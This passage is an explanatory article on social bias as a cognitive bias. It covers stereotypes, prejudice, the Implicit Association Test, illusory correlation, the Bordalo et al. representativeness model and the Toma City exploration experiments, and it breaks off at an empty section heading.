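# Social bias as a cognitive bias: how stereotypes form, how they lead to discrimination, and what reduces them

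## What bias, stereotype, prejudice and discrimination mean

Social bias is a systematic tendency to judge or treat people differently because of the group they belong to, such as their sex, race, age or religion. Psychologists, sociologists and economists explain it in different ways. In one influential explanation, it is a kind of cognitive bias, a predictable error that comes from how people simplify hard judgements. This explanation relies on several terms that people often use interchangeably, and a hiring decision can show how they differ.

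Suppose a recruiter is choosing between a man and a woman for an engineering job. Both have the same degree, six years of similar experience and equally warm references. The recruiter believes that women tend to leave demanding jobs sooner, which is a stereotype. He also feels less at ease with women in technical roles, which is prejudice. He interviews the man and rejects the woman, which is discrimination.

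A stereotype is a generalised belief about the members of a group. It may be flattering, like the belief that East Asian people are good at mathematics, and it may be accurate or inaccurate. Prejudice is a feeling or attitude towards people because of their group. Discrimination is unequal treatment of people because of their group.

Scholars define these terms differently. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whose 1954 book *The Nature of Prejudice* shaped the field, defined ethnic prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". Lindemann (2026), in *The process of racial discrimination*, follows him in treating prejudice as a combination of a stereotype and a negative attitude. This usage makes the stereotype faulty by definition, whereas defining it separately from prejudice leaves open whether a given stereotype is wrong.

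### Belief, feeling and treatment come apart

The recruiter could reject the woman without disliking women. He might hold only the belief and use it to fill in what her application leaves out. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual by the believed average of their group because information about the individual is lacking.

An employer might also discriminate without believing a stereotype about a group or disliking its members. In a 1948 essay, reprinted in *Sociological Ambivalence and Other Essays* (Merton, 1976), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described an employer who has no hostility to Jewish or Black workers but refuses to hire them because "it might hurt business". He also described a prejudiced employer who stops discriminating because he fears punishment by a Fair Employment Practice Commission, a body with power to enforce the law.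 Merton argued that attitudes and behaviour vary independently, and he sorted people into four types by whether they are prejudiced and whether they discriminate.

| Merton's type | Prejudiced? | Discriminates? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-weather liberal | No | No | An employer who believes in equal access and hires accordingly, whatever the pressure |
| Fair-weather liberal | No | Yes | A union leader who backs racial exclusion to keep the support of powerful members |
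| Fair-weather illiberal | Yes | No | A businessman who serves people he despises because they are a profitable market |
| Active bigot | Yes | Yes | A church leader who refuses to sit at a banquet table because a Black person is present |

Merton drew the distinction for a practical purpose, since two employers who turn away the same applicant may need different remedies. The fair-weather illiberal feels strain when he treats people equally, and he will go back to discriminating when the pressure on him ends. The fair-weather liberal feels strain when he discriminates, so persuasion and the company of people who don't discriminate may be enough to change him. The typology shows that these combinations are possible, but finding out how common each one is requires counting.

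*Prejudice and discrimination* (Sithole, 2025) describes a well-known study from the early 1930s, in which the social scientist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple at a time of strong prejudice against Asian people. Only one of the hotels, motels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90 percent of the replies said no. The comparison is imperfect, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had greeted the couple, and refusing strangers on paper is easier than refusing them at the door.

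Other combinations are possible. A recruiter may believe that women leave jobs sooner but feel no hostility toward them, and may set the belief aside because the firm has told him to judge each applicant on their record. Another may feel uneasy about a group without being able to name any belief he holds about it.

Unequal outcomes can arise even when nobody involved holds a stereotype or feels prejudice. Lindemann gives the example of firms that recruit through their employees' contacts. The practice looks neutral, but it favours people who resemble the existing staff and shuts out people with a migration background. *Ethnic and gender discrimination in the private rental housing market in Finland* distinguishes this "disparate impact" from "differential treatment", in which someone is treated worse because of a characteristic such as ethnicity. The idea that social bias is a cognitive bias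 applies mainly to differential treatment, since it concerns the mind of the person deciding.

### Shortcuts, errors and fast judgement

The recruiter wants to know how well each candidate would do the job over several years, but he can't observe that. He may instead answer an easier question, such as which of the two reminds him of good engineers he has known, without noticing the switch. A heuristic is a mental shortcut like this, which answers a hard question from little information.

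The modern study of heuristics owes most to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) described three. People judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles the category. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They estimate a number by starting from whatever figure is at hand and adjusting it. In one of the paper's problems, people read about Steve, a meek and tidy man with a passion for detail, and rank the occupations he might have. They rank them in the same order by likelihood as by how closely Steve resembles the stereotype of each. He resembles the stereotype of a librarian, and people overlook that there are far more farmers than librarians.

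A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a standard such as accuracy or logic. A recruiter who marks women down slightly every time is biased, even if his total error is smaller than that of a tired colleague who misreads applications at random and whose mistakes favour nobody. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* lists examples from outside social life, including overconfidence in one's own accuracy and continuing to fund a failing project because one has already spent so much on it.

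Researchers disagree about how harshly to judge heuristics. *Recognizing the Known Unknowns* describes two schools. One, which goes back to Kahneman and Tversky, stresses how often these shortcuts mislead. The other, which Herbert Simon began and Gerd Gigerenzer continued, holds that a rule that ignores most of the information can do nearly as well as a full analysis if it suits its setting. The schools are closer than this summary suggests, since Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "highly economical and usually effective" in the same abstract in which they warned of predictable errors. Researchers also disagree about whether a stereotype counts as an error at all, which depends on the standard applied.

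Heuristics are often discussed alongside the distinction between fast and slow judgement, which Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made popular. Fast judgement takes little effort and relies on shortcuts, while slow judgement is deliberate and tiring. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked the ball's price, many people immediately say ten cents, but a little arithmetic shows that it is five.

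*Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks* notes that several studies behind the book came under scrutiny in psychology's "replication crisis", and that critics faulted them for small samples. Current versions of the theory, which *Emotion Beyond Bias* reviews, define fast processes as those that run without working memory (the small store of information a person can hold in mind at once) and slow processes as those that need it. In these versions, fast judgments can be right, because a practised person can have sound logical intuitions. Some researchers doubt that there are two kinds of process at all. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* describes an experiment in which people judged emotional expressions on faces, either by intuition or by deliberation, and the same brain networks were active in both cases. This is fairly weak evidence for a single process, since one network can do more than one job,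 but it is a reason to treat "fast" and "slow" as descriptions of how people judge and to be wary of claims that the mind has two separate mechanisms.

### Implicit bias and the Implicit Association Test

Unlike the recruiter in the opening example, who knew what he believed, many people who make biased decisions would sincerely deny holding any such belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home, yet may distrust feedback from female colleagues or hire men over equally qualified women. Part of the reason may be an implicit bias, which is an automatic association with a group that a person may not endorse or notice.

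The psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji introduced the idea of implicit attitudes in 1995 and defined them as traces of past experience that people cannot identify, or identify wrongly, when they look inward. Later findings have challenged the assumption that people are unaware of their implicit biases. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* points out that researchers use "implicit bias" for the association itself, the process that activates it and the behaviour that results. Using the term only for the association makes it possible to ask whether the association leads to the behaviour.

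The best-known test for such associations is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, a timed sorting task. In the version on gender and careers, words such as "Michelle" or "Business" appear one at a time on a screen, and the person sorts each one by pressing a left or right key. In one round, female names and family words share a key, and male names and career words share the other. In a second round the pairing switches, so female names share a key with career words. Someone who links women with family more readily than with careers will be faster and make fewer mistakes in the first round. The score comes mainly from the difference in average speed between the two rounds, and a score of zero means the person was equally quick in both.

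In a review of more than 700,000 people who took a race version of the Implicit Association Test, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, over 70 percent of the white participants found it easier to pair Black faces with negative words and white faces with positive ones. The exact share depends on which score counts as neutral. Some critics place the neutral point above zero and argue that the usual scoring overstates the proportion of people with a preference for white faces by about 30 percent. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, defend the original zero point with a combined analysis of 36 studies.

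There is less dispute that a single IAT score reveals little about a person. When people take the test twice, their two scores correlate at about 0.50 on average (1 would be perfect agreement), so roughly half of the variation in scores is stable and the rest depends on the occasion. Greenwald and colleagues consider this good enough for comparing groups but inadequate for diagnosing an individual. Averaging eight tests taken over two years raised the reliability to 0.89. *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* compared six such instruments and found wide margins of error around individual scores on all of them, though the IAT and its variants did better than the others. Consistent scores do not necessarily predict what people do.

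### Two research traditions and one word

The word "bias" has different meanings in two fields. In research on judgement and decision-making, bias means that irrelevant information unduly influences what someone perceives, believes or does. A standard example is hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it all along, which does not involve social groups. In research on relations between groups, bias means favouring one social group, usually one's own, over another in attitudes, beliefs or behaviour.

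If an applicant's sex has no bearing on the work, a recruiter's decision to favour one sex is biased in both senses. The two senses don't always apply together. In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, Axt and To (2024) give the example of bias against drunk drivers, which many people would call a justified preference against a group. They add that biases between groups seem to depend more on culture than other errors of judgement do, because they draw on shared ideas about which groups have status or worth.

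The two traditions also overlap. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke used the term "mental contamination" for cases where an automatic mental process leads someone to a judgement they would not want to make. Their examples include a shopper swayed by the wording of an advertisement, which fits one tradition, and a teacher who unknowingly favours a good-looking pupil, which fits the other.

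Despite this overlap, the two traditions seldom draw on each other's work. Axt and To examined papers from 2022 that cited three prominent reviews of debiasing, which means any method meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant information on a judgement. Only 3 percent came from research on prejudice or discrimination between groups. Among the papers that cited three prominent reviews of bias between groups, they found none from the field of judgement and decision-making. Six reviews and a single year make a small sample, and citation counts miss ideas that spread in other ways, but a count of zero in one direction is hard to attribute to chance alone.

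### The account in six claims

Treating social bias as a cognitive bias combines the two meanings of "bias". On this account, people favour some groups over others at least partly because their mental shortcuts lead them into error. This most naturally fits unintended discrimination, where people act against their own goals. Axt and To limit their argument to such cases. They exclude people who consciously want to express prejudice, whom they describe as a non-trivial part of the population, and discrimination that comes from loyalty to one's own group.

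The account has five premises and a practical conclusion, and the following sections test each of these six claims. The claims are partly independent. Someone could accept that people sort one another into categories but deny that they do it too widely. The claim about evolution concerns origins, so the others could be true without it.

1. Limited minds use shortcuts. People have too little time, attention and memory to work every judgement out in full. Allport called this the "principle of least effort".
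2. Social categories serve as shortcuts. Sex, age or race is often visible at a glance, and a belief about the category gives the recruiter an answer about the person in front of him.
3. People apply these shortcuts too widely. They stretch a belief about a group to members it does not fit, or hold on to it when better information about the individual is available.
4. The tendency once paid. Quick generalisation about groups helped people in the human past to survive or cooperate, and so it persisted.
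5. The tendency produces unequal treatment. The overextended belief enters decisions about whom to hire, trust or help, and two equal applicants get different answers.
6. Methods that correct judgement should therefore reduce discrimination. If the recruiter's decision goes wrong in the way that other judgements go wrong, then techniques that improve other judgements, such as settling the criteria before reading any application, ought to improve his.

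## How mental shortcuts exaggerate differences between groups

If social categories are mental shortcuts that save effort, people should rely on them more when they are busy or tired. These shortcuts may also change what people believe about groups, by exaggerating small differences or suggesting differences that their evidence doesn't support. Researchers have found better evidence for this second claim than for the first.

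### Saving effort

If a stereotype saves effort, someone who uses one should have attention left over for another task. Neil Macrae, Alan Milne and Galen Bodenhausen tested this in *Stereotypes as energy-saving devices* (1994) by asking students to form impressions of four people while a tape played a passage about the geography and economy of Indonesia. The students read each person's name and a list of ten traits. Half the students also saw a label beside each name, such as "doctor" or "skinhead", and half of the traits suited the label.

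The students who saw labels later remembered about twice as many of the traits that fit the labels. They also did better on a test about Indonesia, answering about 8.8 of 20 questions correctly, against 6.7 for the others. In a second study, the researchers flashed the labels too briefly for anyone to notice and found the same saving in attention, which suggests that people can benefit from a stereotype without choosing to use it. A third study replicated the effect, measuring spare attention instead by how quickly people responded to an interrupting signal.

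These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The researchers picked traits that fitted the labels, so the stereotype was a reliable guide to the people described. The studies show that a label helps people organise information that agrees with it, but not that the students misjudged anyone.

The saving may also be less dependable than it once seemed. In *Do Stereotypes Simplify Cognitive Processing?*, Henesy (2021) repeated the first study with similar materials and procedures, while trying to fix some of its limitations. The labels did not help participants with the second task. One failed replication in an undergraduate thesis does not overturn three published studies, but the original experiments were small by current standards, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

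A second test is whether people stereotype more when they have less mental energy. *Stereotypes as Judgmental Heuristics* (Bodenhausen, 1990) used the fact that some people are most alert in the morning and others in the evening. In one of its two studies, students judged cases of alleged misconduct. In some cases, the accused belonged to a group that people associate with the offence, such as an athlete accused of cheating in an exam. Stereotypes swayed students' judgements much more when they were least alert, in the morning for "night people" and in the evening for "morning people". The time of day alone cannot explain this effect, because it reversed between the two kinds of people.

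Much larger but less controlled evidence comes from the Implicit Association Test. *Implicit associations have a circadian rhythm* analysed the scores of more than a million people, found a clear daily pattern, and concluded that the test measures both the strength of an association and a person's current ability to hold it back. However, participants chose when to take the test, and those who take it at three in the morning may differ from those who take it at noon.

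Tiredness and distraction could explain when people fall back on a stereotype, but not what the stereotype contains or why it so often overstates how much two groups differ.

### Illusory correlation

People may see a link between a group and a kind of behaviour when the evidence contains no such link. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation. The standard demonstration is David Hamilton and Robert Gifford's *Illusory Correlation in Interpersonal Perception* (1976). They showed people 39 short statements, each about a member of "Group A" or "Group B" who did something good, such as visiting a sick friend in hospital, or something bad. The groups were identified only by letter, so nobody could have an existing prejudice about either one.

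| | Good acts | Bad acts | Share of good acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Group B | 9 | 4 | 69% |

In Hamilton and Gifford's first experiment, people learned about good and bad acts by members of two groups. Group A appeared twice as often as Group B, and good acts outnumbered bad ones, but the proportion of good acts was the same in both groups. When people tried to recall which group had done what, they attributed about half of the twelve bad acts to Group B, which had committed only four. They also rated Group B less favourably. In a second experiment, good acts were rarer than bad ones, and people attributed too many good acts to the smaller group and rated it more favourably. The effect therefore doesn't come from a general dislike of small or unfamiliar groups.

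Hamilton and Gifford attributed the result to distinctiveness. Members of Group B and bad acts were both rare, so people were more likely to notice and remember a bad act by a member of Group B. On this view, a crime by a member of a minority leaves a stronger impression than the same crime by a member of the majority.

The psychologists Klaus Fiedler and Eliot Smith later offered a simpler explanation, which doesn't assume that people remember rare events better. People learn imperfectly, and they learn less about a group they have seen less often. Suppose someone starts out neutral, as if they had already seen four good and four bad acts from each group. After reading the statements, they would judge Group A to be 65 percent good (22 acts out of 34) and Group B to be 62 percent good (13 out of 21). Both estimates are below the true 69 percent, but the estimate for the smaller group is lower.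 Smith showed that a computer model of ordinary memory, with no extra weight for rare events, reproduces the effect.

Two other accounts explain the effect by how people try to tell the groups apart. Craig McGarty and colleagues proposed that people who hear about two groups assume the groups differ and look for the difference. Group A has ten more good acts than bad ones and Group B only five more, so "A is the good group" is the easiest distinction to draw. They found the effect even when people were told very little about the groups' members. Jeffrey Sherman, John Kruschke and colleagues proposed that people learn about the common group first, then attend to whatever seems to set the rarer group apart from it.

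These explanations differ on whether more information would reduce the error. If it arises because people have little information about the smaller group, seeing more of that group should shrink it. But if people are looking for a contrast between the groups, the error could persist despite a good deal of extra information, because they would keep looking. The experiments used invented groups and a few minutes of reading, so they show how a false link can begin but not how long it lasts once people meet real members of the group.

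### Representativeness

Most groups that people stereotype do differ a little in some respect. The most exact account of what people do with such differences comes from four economists, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*. They built on work by Tversky and Kahneman, who had written in 1983 that a trait represents a group well if it is much more common there than in a relevant comparison group. The economists turned that remark into a formula. For a group G, a comparison group −G and a trait or "type" t, the representativeness of t is

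R = Pr(t|G) / Pr(t|−G)

R is the share of group G that has the trait divided by the share of the comparison group that has it. If R is 1, the trait is equally common in both groups and doesn't distinguish them. If R is 2, the trait is twice as common in G as in the comparison group.

The economists then assume that traits with a high R come to mind first and so receive too much weight. Each trait's believed share is its true share multiplied by a weight that rises with R. Dividing by the total makes the believed shares add up to 100 percent. One version of the weight that Bordalo and colleagues propose is R raised to a power θ (theta), which gives

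believed share of t = Pr(t|G) × R^θ / (sum of the same product over all types)

When θ is 0, every weight is 1 and the belief is accurate. The larger θ is, the more the belief exaggerates how common the group's distinctive traits are.

#### The example of Florida

Many Americans think of Florida as a state of old people. The first three columns of figures below come from the 2010 census table that Bordalo and colleagues use, together with the ratio of the first two. The last two columns apply the formula with θ set to 1 and to 3, arbitrary values that serve only to show how the distortion grows with θ.

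| Age | Florida | United States | R | Believed share (θ = 1) | Believed share (θ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 23.5% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 36.0% |

With θ at 1, the weight for the oldest bracket is its R, 1.33. Multiplying 17.4 by 1.33 gives 23.1, which is 22.6 percent of 102.0, the sum of the four products. This imagined observer thinks that more than a fifth of Floridians are 65 or over, when about a sixth are. With θ at 3, the observer thinks the oldest bracket is the largest, although it is the smallest. The largest bracket is 20 to 44, but Florida has a slightly smaller share of people that age than the country as a whole, so the bracket does not distinguish the state.

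Bordalo and colleagues also describe a cruder version, in which people recall only the few most representative types. Someone who recalled only the two most representative age brackets would believe that 39 percent of Floridians are 65 or over, the other 61 percent are 45 to 64, and nobody is younger.

The formula depends on the gap between groups, not on how common the trait is, as more recent figures show. According to the Census Bureau's *Florida's 180th Anniversary of Statehood* (2025), people aged 65 or over made up 21.7 percent of Florida and 17.7 percent of the nation in 2023. Florida has grown older since 2010, but R for this bracket has fallen from 1.33 to 1.23 because the rest of the country has aged proportionally faster. If the model is right, people should now exaggerate the age of Floridians less than they did in 2010, even though more Floridians are old.

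Bordalo and colleagues think that people overestimate how common a stereotypical trait is because a group's most distinctive trait comes to mind at once and their estimate stays close to it. Another possible explanation is that people misread the question, so that when asked how likely a Floridian is to be old, they answer how likely an old person is to be a Floridian. The economists argue against this using the stereotype that the Irish have red hair. Only about 10 percent of Irish people do, and people guess too high. Ireland is so small that a red-haired person picked from the whole world is very unlikely to be Irish, so people who confused the two questions would guess too low.

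#### Why similar groups suffer most

If two groups are identical, R is 1 for every trait and the model implies no distortion. The worst errors arise when groups are nearly alike and differ mainly in something rare. Groups that are nearly alike usually have the same most common type, but that type can't be the most distinctive one for both, so at least one group's stereotype will be built on a less common type. In the Florida example, this happens to both groups. The largest age bracket in each population is 20 to 44, but the most distinctive Floridian is over 65 and the most distinctive American, compared with Floridians, is under 20.

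In a May 2012 Gallup poll, which Bordalo and colleagues discuss in their appendix, 58 percent of Republicans said that God created humans in their present form, and 5 percent said that humans evolved without God's involvement. Among Democrats, the figures were 41 and 19 percent. Picturing a Republican as a creationist is fairly accurate, since creationism is both the most common Republican view and the one that most distinguishes Republicans. The most distinctive Democratic view is belief in evolution without God, which is nearly four times as common among Democrats as among Republicans. But picturing a Democrat as holding that view is usually wrong, because fewer than one Democrat in five held it and more than twice as many were creationists.

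Mental shortcuts exaggerate differences in rare traits the most because R is a ratio. Florida's share of people over 65 is 4.3 percentage points above the national share, which makes R 1.33. The same gap in the 20–44 bracket would make R only 1.13. Bordalo and colleagues cite ethnic stereotypes about crime and terrorism as a severe case, because they overlook that the great majority of people in every group are honest and peaceful.

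When two groups are very different, the most common type of person in each also tends to be the most distinctive. Most Swedes are blond, unlike most Europeans, so the stereotype of the blond Swede is reasonably accurate.

#### The kernel of truth

Psychologists use the phrase "kernel of truth" for the idea that stereotypes exaggerate differences that really exist. The model explains how this could happen. Suppose that a trait can be ranked from low to high, like age or income, and that R rises steadily along the scale, as it does in the Florida table. Bordalo and colleagues prove that people in the model will then overestimate the higher group's average and underestimate the lower group's, so they will be right about which group is higher but will exaggerate the difference.

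In 2013, men averaged 531 points out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, a test for American college applicants, and women averaged 499. The distributions overlapped almost entirely, but men were twice as likely as women to get a perfect score, so very high scores are distinctive of men. Anyone who lets those rare scores shape their picture of the average man and woman will greatly overestimate the gap. Bordalo and colleagues cite experiments in which both men and women underestimated women's performance on simple arithmetic, even when past performance was taken into account, and suggest that this mechanism may be part of the reason.

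People can also exaggerate differences in how varied groups are. If immigrants have the same average skill as residents but include more people at both extremes, the model implies that people will think of immigrants as either highly skilled or unskilled and neglect the many in between.

The model applies only where groups really differ, so it cannot explain stereotypes about groups that don't. How often stereotypes are partly true is a separate and disputed question.

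#### A bias that is not specific to people

Because the formula isn't specific to social groups, Bordalo and colleagues can also apply it to a classic problem about a medical test. Suppose 5 percent of people have a disease, and the test detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 45 of the 50 sick people and about 48 of the 950 healthy people will test positive, so slightly fewer than half of those who test positive are sick. Many people guess a much higher share. In the model, "people who tested positive" is a group, and sickness is its most distinctive trait, roughly 88 times as common as among people who tested negative. People therefore give sickness too much weight, as they do old age in the case of Florida. This is the closest link in the literature between stereotyping and the errors that Kahneman and Tversky studied, because the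 same rule produces both.

### Changing the comparison group

If people form stereotypes by contrast, their picture of a group should change when they compare it with a different group, even if the group itself stays the same. The Irish stand out for their red hair when compared with other Europeans, but for being Catholic when compared with the Scots, who have about as much red hair. The theory that people simply recall a group's most common traits does not predict this shift.

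Bordalo and colleagues tested the prediction with drawings, to keep real prejudices out of it. Participants had 15 seconds to look at 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys in coloured T-shirts, too little time to memorise the numbers. After some unrelated questions, they were paid for accurate answers about what they had seen. In the control condition each group wore 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. In the other condition the girls looked exactly the same, but the boys' 12 green shirts were blue, so that only girls wore green. (The researchers varied which colours played which part.)

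In the control condition, 35 percent of answers wrongly named the less common colour as the most common one. The figure rose to 46 percent when that colour had become distinctive of a group. Participants also underestimated how many more purple shirts there were than green, and the error was larger in the second condition. There was one more purple shirt than green, but the average estimate was 0.54 more in the control condition and 0.72 fewer in the other.

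This experiment, the most refined of several, had 301 participants. Pooling all the experiments of this simple kind, with 741 people in six samples, gave an increase of 9.3 percentage points, and the effect was in the predicted direction in five of the six samples. Support was weaker in experiments where the types had a natural order. There, the effect was in the predicted direction in three of five samples, and the pooled result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect is probably real but modest. It is also unclear when it occurs. In the model it happens during recall, but a colour that only one group wears may instead draw more attention during those 15 seconds.

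### Beliefs about liberals and conservatives

Bordalo and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears outside the laboratory, using US political surveys that record both what people think and what others believe they think. One dataset covered 45 moral questions answered by 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives. The other came from the American National Election Survey, with more than 20,000 respondents between 1964 and 2012, and included ten political issues that the survey asked about in several years. The two datasets gave 111 comparisons, counting each issue in each year separately.

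In 109 of the 111 cases, people believed the typical liberal and the typical conservative were further apart than they really were. The average exaggeration was 0.62 of a step on scales of six or seven steps, and it varied by issue as the model implies. On whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, the most common conservative answer was also the most distinctive, and people's beliefs about conservatives were almost exactly right (a believed average of 2.90 against a true one of 2.99). On whether it matters morally that someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person, the distinctive conservative answers were far from the common ones. People thought conservatives cared much less about this than they did, putting their average at 3.15 when it was 4.21.

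Beliefs about each side also depended on the views of the other side. Holding conservatives' own views constant, people rated conservatives about 0.6 of a step less conservative for each step that liberals' true average was more conservative. Someone just recalling what conservatives think would have no reason to take liberals' views into account. The economists' model also fitted the data better than one in which people remember only the most common positions. It fitted best when they assumed that people forget only the two or so least distinctive positions, a much milder distortion than a caricature. The pattern held for the beliefs of liberals and for those of conservatives.

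This evidence is weaker than the experiment in one respect. Researchers can't change which groups voters compare, so other causes could produce the same pattern. Party leaders and news coverage may make extreme positions more familiar, and Bordalo and colleagues accept that how often people encounter something also affects what they recall. Another problem is that the election survey asked where the two parties stand, but the economists treated the answers as beliefs about the parties' supporters. If the parties take stronger positions than their supporters do, some of the apparent exaggeration is an accurate description of the parties. This problem cannot explain the whole result, because answers to the moral questions, which asked directly about a "typical" liberal or conservative, show slightly more exaggeration (0.66 of a step against 0.59).

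## How early experience creates stereotypes where no difference exists

People can come to believe that groups differ even when the groups are identical and equally easy to meet. This happens when people choose whom to deal with and tend to go back to those who treated them well. The explanations covered so far don't apply here, because representativeness exaggerates real differences and illusory correlation arises when people see less of one group than of another.

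### Trying something new or repeating what worked

A person who has found a decent plumber can call the same one next time or try another. Calling the same one is safe. Trying another risks a bad repair, but it is the only way to learn whether there are better plumbers. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and they study it with a puzzle about a gambler facing a row of slot machines that pay out at unknown rates. Each pull teaches him something about one machine but uses up a chance to try another. A sensible gambler tries several machines and then settles on one that pays well. He never learns the exact odds on the rest, and he has no reason to, because his goal is to win money.

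Choosing people in this way is adaptive exploration, which means learning about options only as much as needed to find a rewarding one, so the others remain poorly known. Researchers had already described how this can go wrong when someone who believes that strangers can't be trusted avoids them, and so never sees the evidence that would correct the belief. In that case, the person starts with a false belief or a bad experience. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) examined whether false beliefs could arise without either, among groups that were all equally good.

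### How a lucky start becomes a belief

In the model, a player needs help 40 times. Each time, the player picks one of four groups, asks one of its members and finds out whether that person helps. Members of every group help 90 percent of the time, but the player doesn't know this.

The player's belief about a group takes the form of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible rate of helping is, from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α (alpha) and β (beta), fix its shape. Both start at 1, which makes the curve flat, so that every rate is equally likely. Each time a member of the group helps, α goes up by one, and each refusal raises β by one. The rate that the player expects is

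expected rate = α / (α + β)

which begins at 0.5 for every group.

The player chooses a group by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one random value from each group's curve and going to the group with the highest draw. A group with a good record usually wins, but a little-known group has a wide curve and sometimes produces a high draw, so the player never quite stops exploring. The player therefore picks each group with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Earlier experiments had found that this rule describes human choices fairly well. Mathematicians have also proved that it performs well over the long run, so if it leads to false beliefs, a careless strategy can't be the reason.

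Suppose that the red group happens to produce the highest draw in the first round, and that the person the player asks does help.

| | Red's α and β | Expected rate, red | Expected rate, each other group | Chance of choosing red next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Red helps once | 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Red helps twice | 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |

The last column follows from the sampling rule. After two good experiences, the player is as likely to return to red as to try one of the three untried groups. After five successes in a row, the player expects red to help 86 percent of the time and returns to it two times in three. A refusal in the first round cuts red's expected rate to 33 percent and the chance of an immediate return to 10 percent, although red is as helpful as the other groups.

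The researchers simulated 50 such players. The players typically settled on one group and rated it above the others. When a program assigned partners at random, the players' estimates for all four groups were close to the truth. Their estimates were also mostly accurate when the groups did differ, with rates of 10, 30, 50 and 90 percent, because they soon found the best group. Players who began with a favourable belief about one group settled on it faster.

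The false belief depends on the player's starting expectations. Untried groups look worse because the player begins by expecting a 50 percent chance of help from everyone, when the true chance is 90 percent. A player who began by expecting nearly everyone to help would misjudge untried groups only slightly. The player is also unsure of the 50 percent estimate, since a flat curve represents complete ignorance about a group. That is hard to call a stereotype unless real people treat their ignorance of a group as a reason to think less of it.

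### The Toma City experiments

The researchers built an online game set in the invented Toma City, which had four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of 399 participants ran a small business there and sought help from one person in each of 40 rounds. Participants earned a point, worth one cent, each time someone helped. Some participants chose whom to approach, while the program picked people at random for the others. At the end, everyone estimated how many times out of 100 a member of each group would earn them a point.

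The main comparison involved 100 of these people, who had no prior information about the groups. For them, every group's true rate was 90. Those who chose freely dealt with their favourite group about 22 times on average and with the others about 10, 7 and 5 times. (These averages add up to 44 instead of 40, perhaps because they leave out groups that a participant never tried.) They estimated the groups' rates, in the same order, at 86, 67, 57 and 42, so they were nearly right about the group they knew best but put the one they knew least at under half its true rate.

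People who met partners at random estimated that the four groups helped 93, 88, 83 and 76 percent of the time. Some of this spread arises because the researchers ranked the groups separately for each person before averaging. These participants met each group ten times, and a group that helps 90 percent of the time may help in all ten meetings or only seven. Even someone who counted perfectly would find, on average, that the luckiest of four such groups had helped about 98 percent of the time and the unluckiest about 80 percent. The evidence for stereotyping is therefore the larger gap between the top and bottom groups among people who chose their partners freely, 44 points compared with 17 for people with random partners.

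Participants also rated each group's warmth and competence, and those who chose freely saw larger differences on these traits too. The more someone had concentrated on one group, the further apart they thought the groups were. Telling participants beforehand that one group was wealthy and generous made these differences larger.

Unlike the other participants, free choosers see a lopsided sample and have a sense of control. A second experiment, with 2,005 people, separated these two factors by adding participants who made no choices and watched a replay of a free chooser's choices. Some saw the original results in the original order, and others saw the same choices with the results shuffled.

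| Condition | Estimates for the four groups, best to worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chose freely | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 32 |
| Replay with original results | 89, 75, 65, 54 | 35 |
| Replay with shuffled results | 91, 79, 70, 59 | 32 |
| Random partners | 90, 84, 77, 68 | 22 |

People who merely watched a replay formed beliefs at least as lopsided as those of people who had chosen, so having control is not the source of the error. The researchers had expected no difference between the two conditions and could only speculate about the reason for the slightly larger spread among the watchers.

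People who saw the results in shuffled order gave slightly less spread-out estimates than people who saw an exact replay, which the researchers took as a sign that the sequence of rewards matters. But their beliefs were still much more uneven than those of people with random partners, so most of the effect seems to come from how seldom people met some groups. This fits the simpler explanation of illusory correlation, in which people start out neutral and learn less about a group they see less often. The Toma City game also shows that people can make a group rarer in their own experience by going back to the group that worked.

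The difference in spread between free choosers and people with random partners fell from 1.14 standard deviations in the first experiment to 0.43 in the second. The second figure is the better estimate because it comes from about 500 people in each condition, compared with about 50 in the first.

Luck determined which group each participant favoured in Toma City, so one might favour the Tufa and the next the Weki. In real life, most people in a society share the same stereotypes. The researchers acknowledge that their model covers only individual beliefs, and suggest that shared ones may need a further step in which people pass their impressions on to each other.

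### How hiring produces warmth and competence

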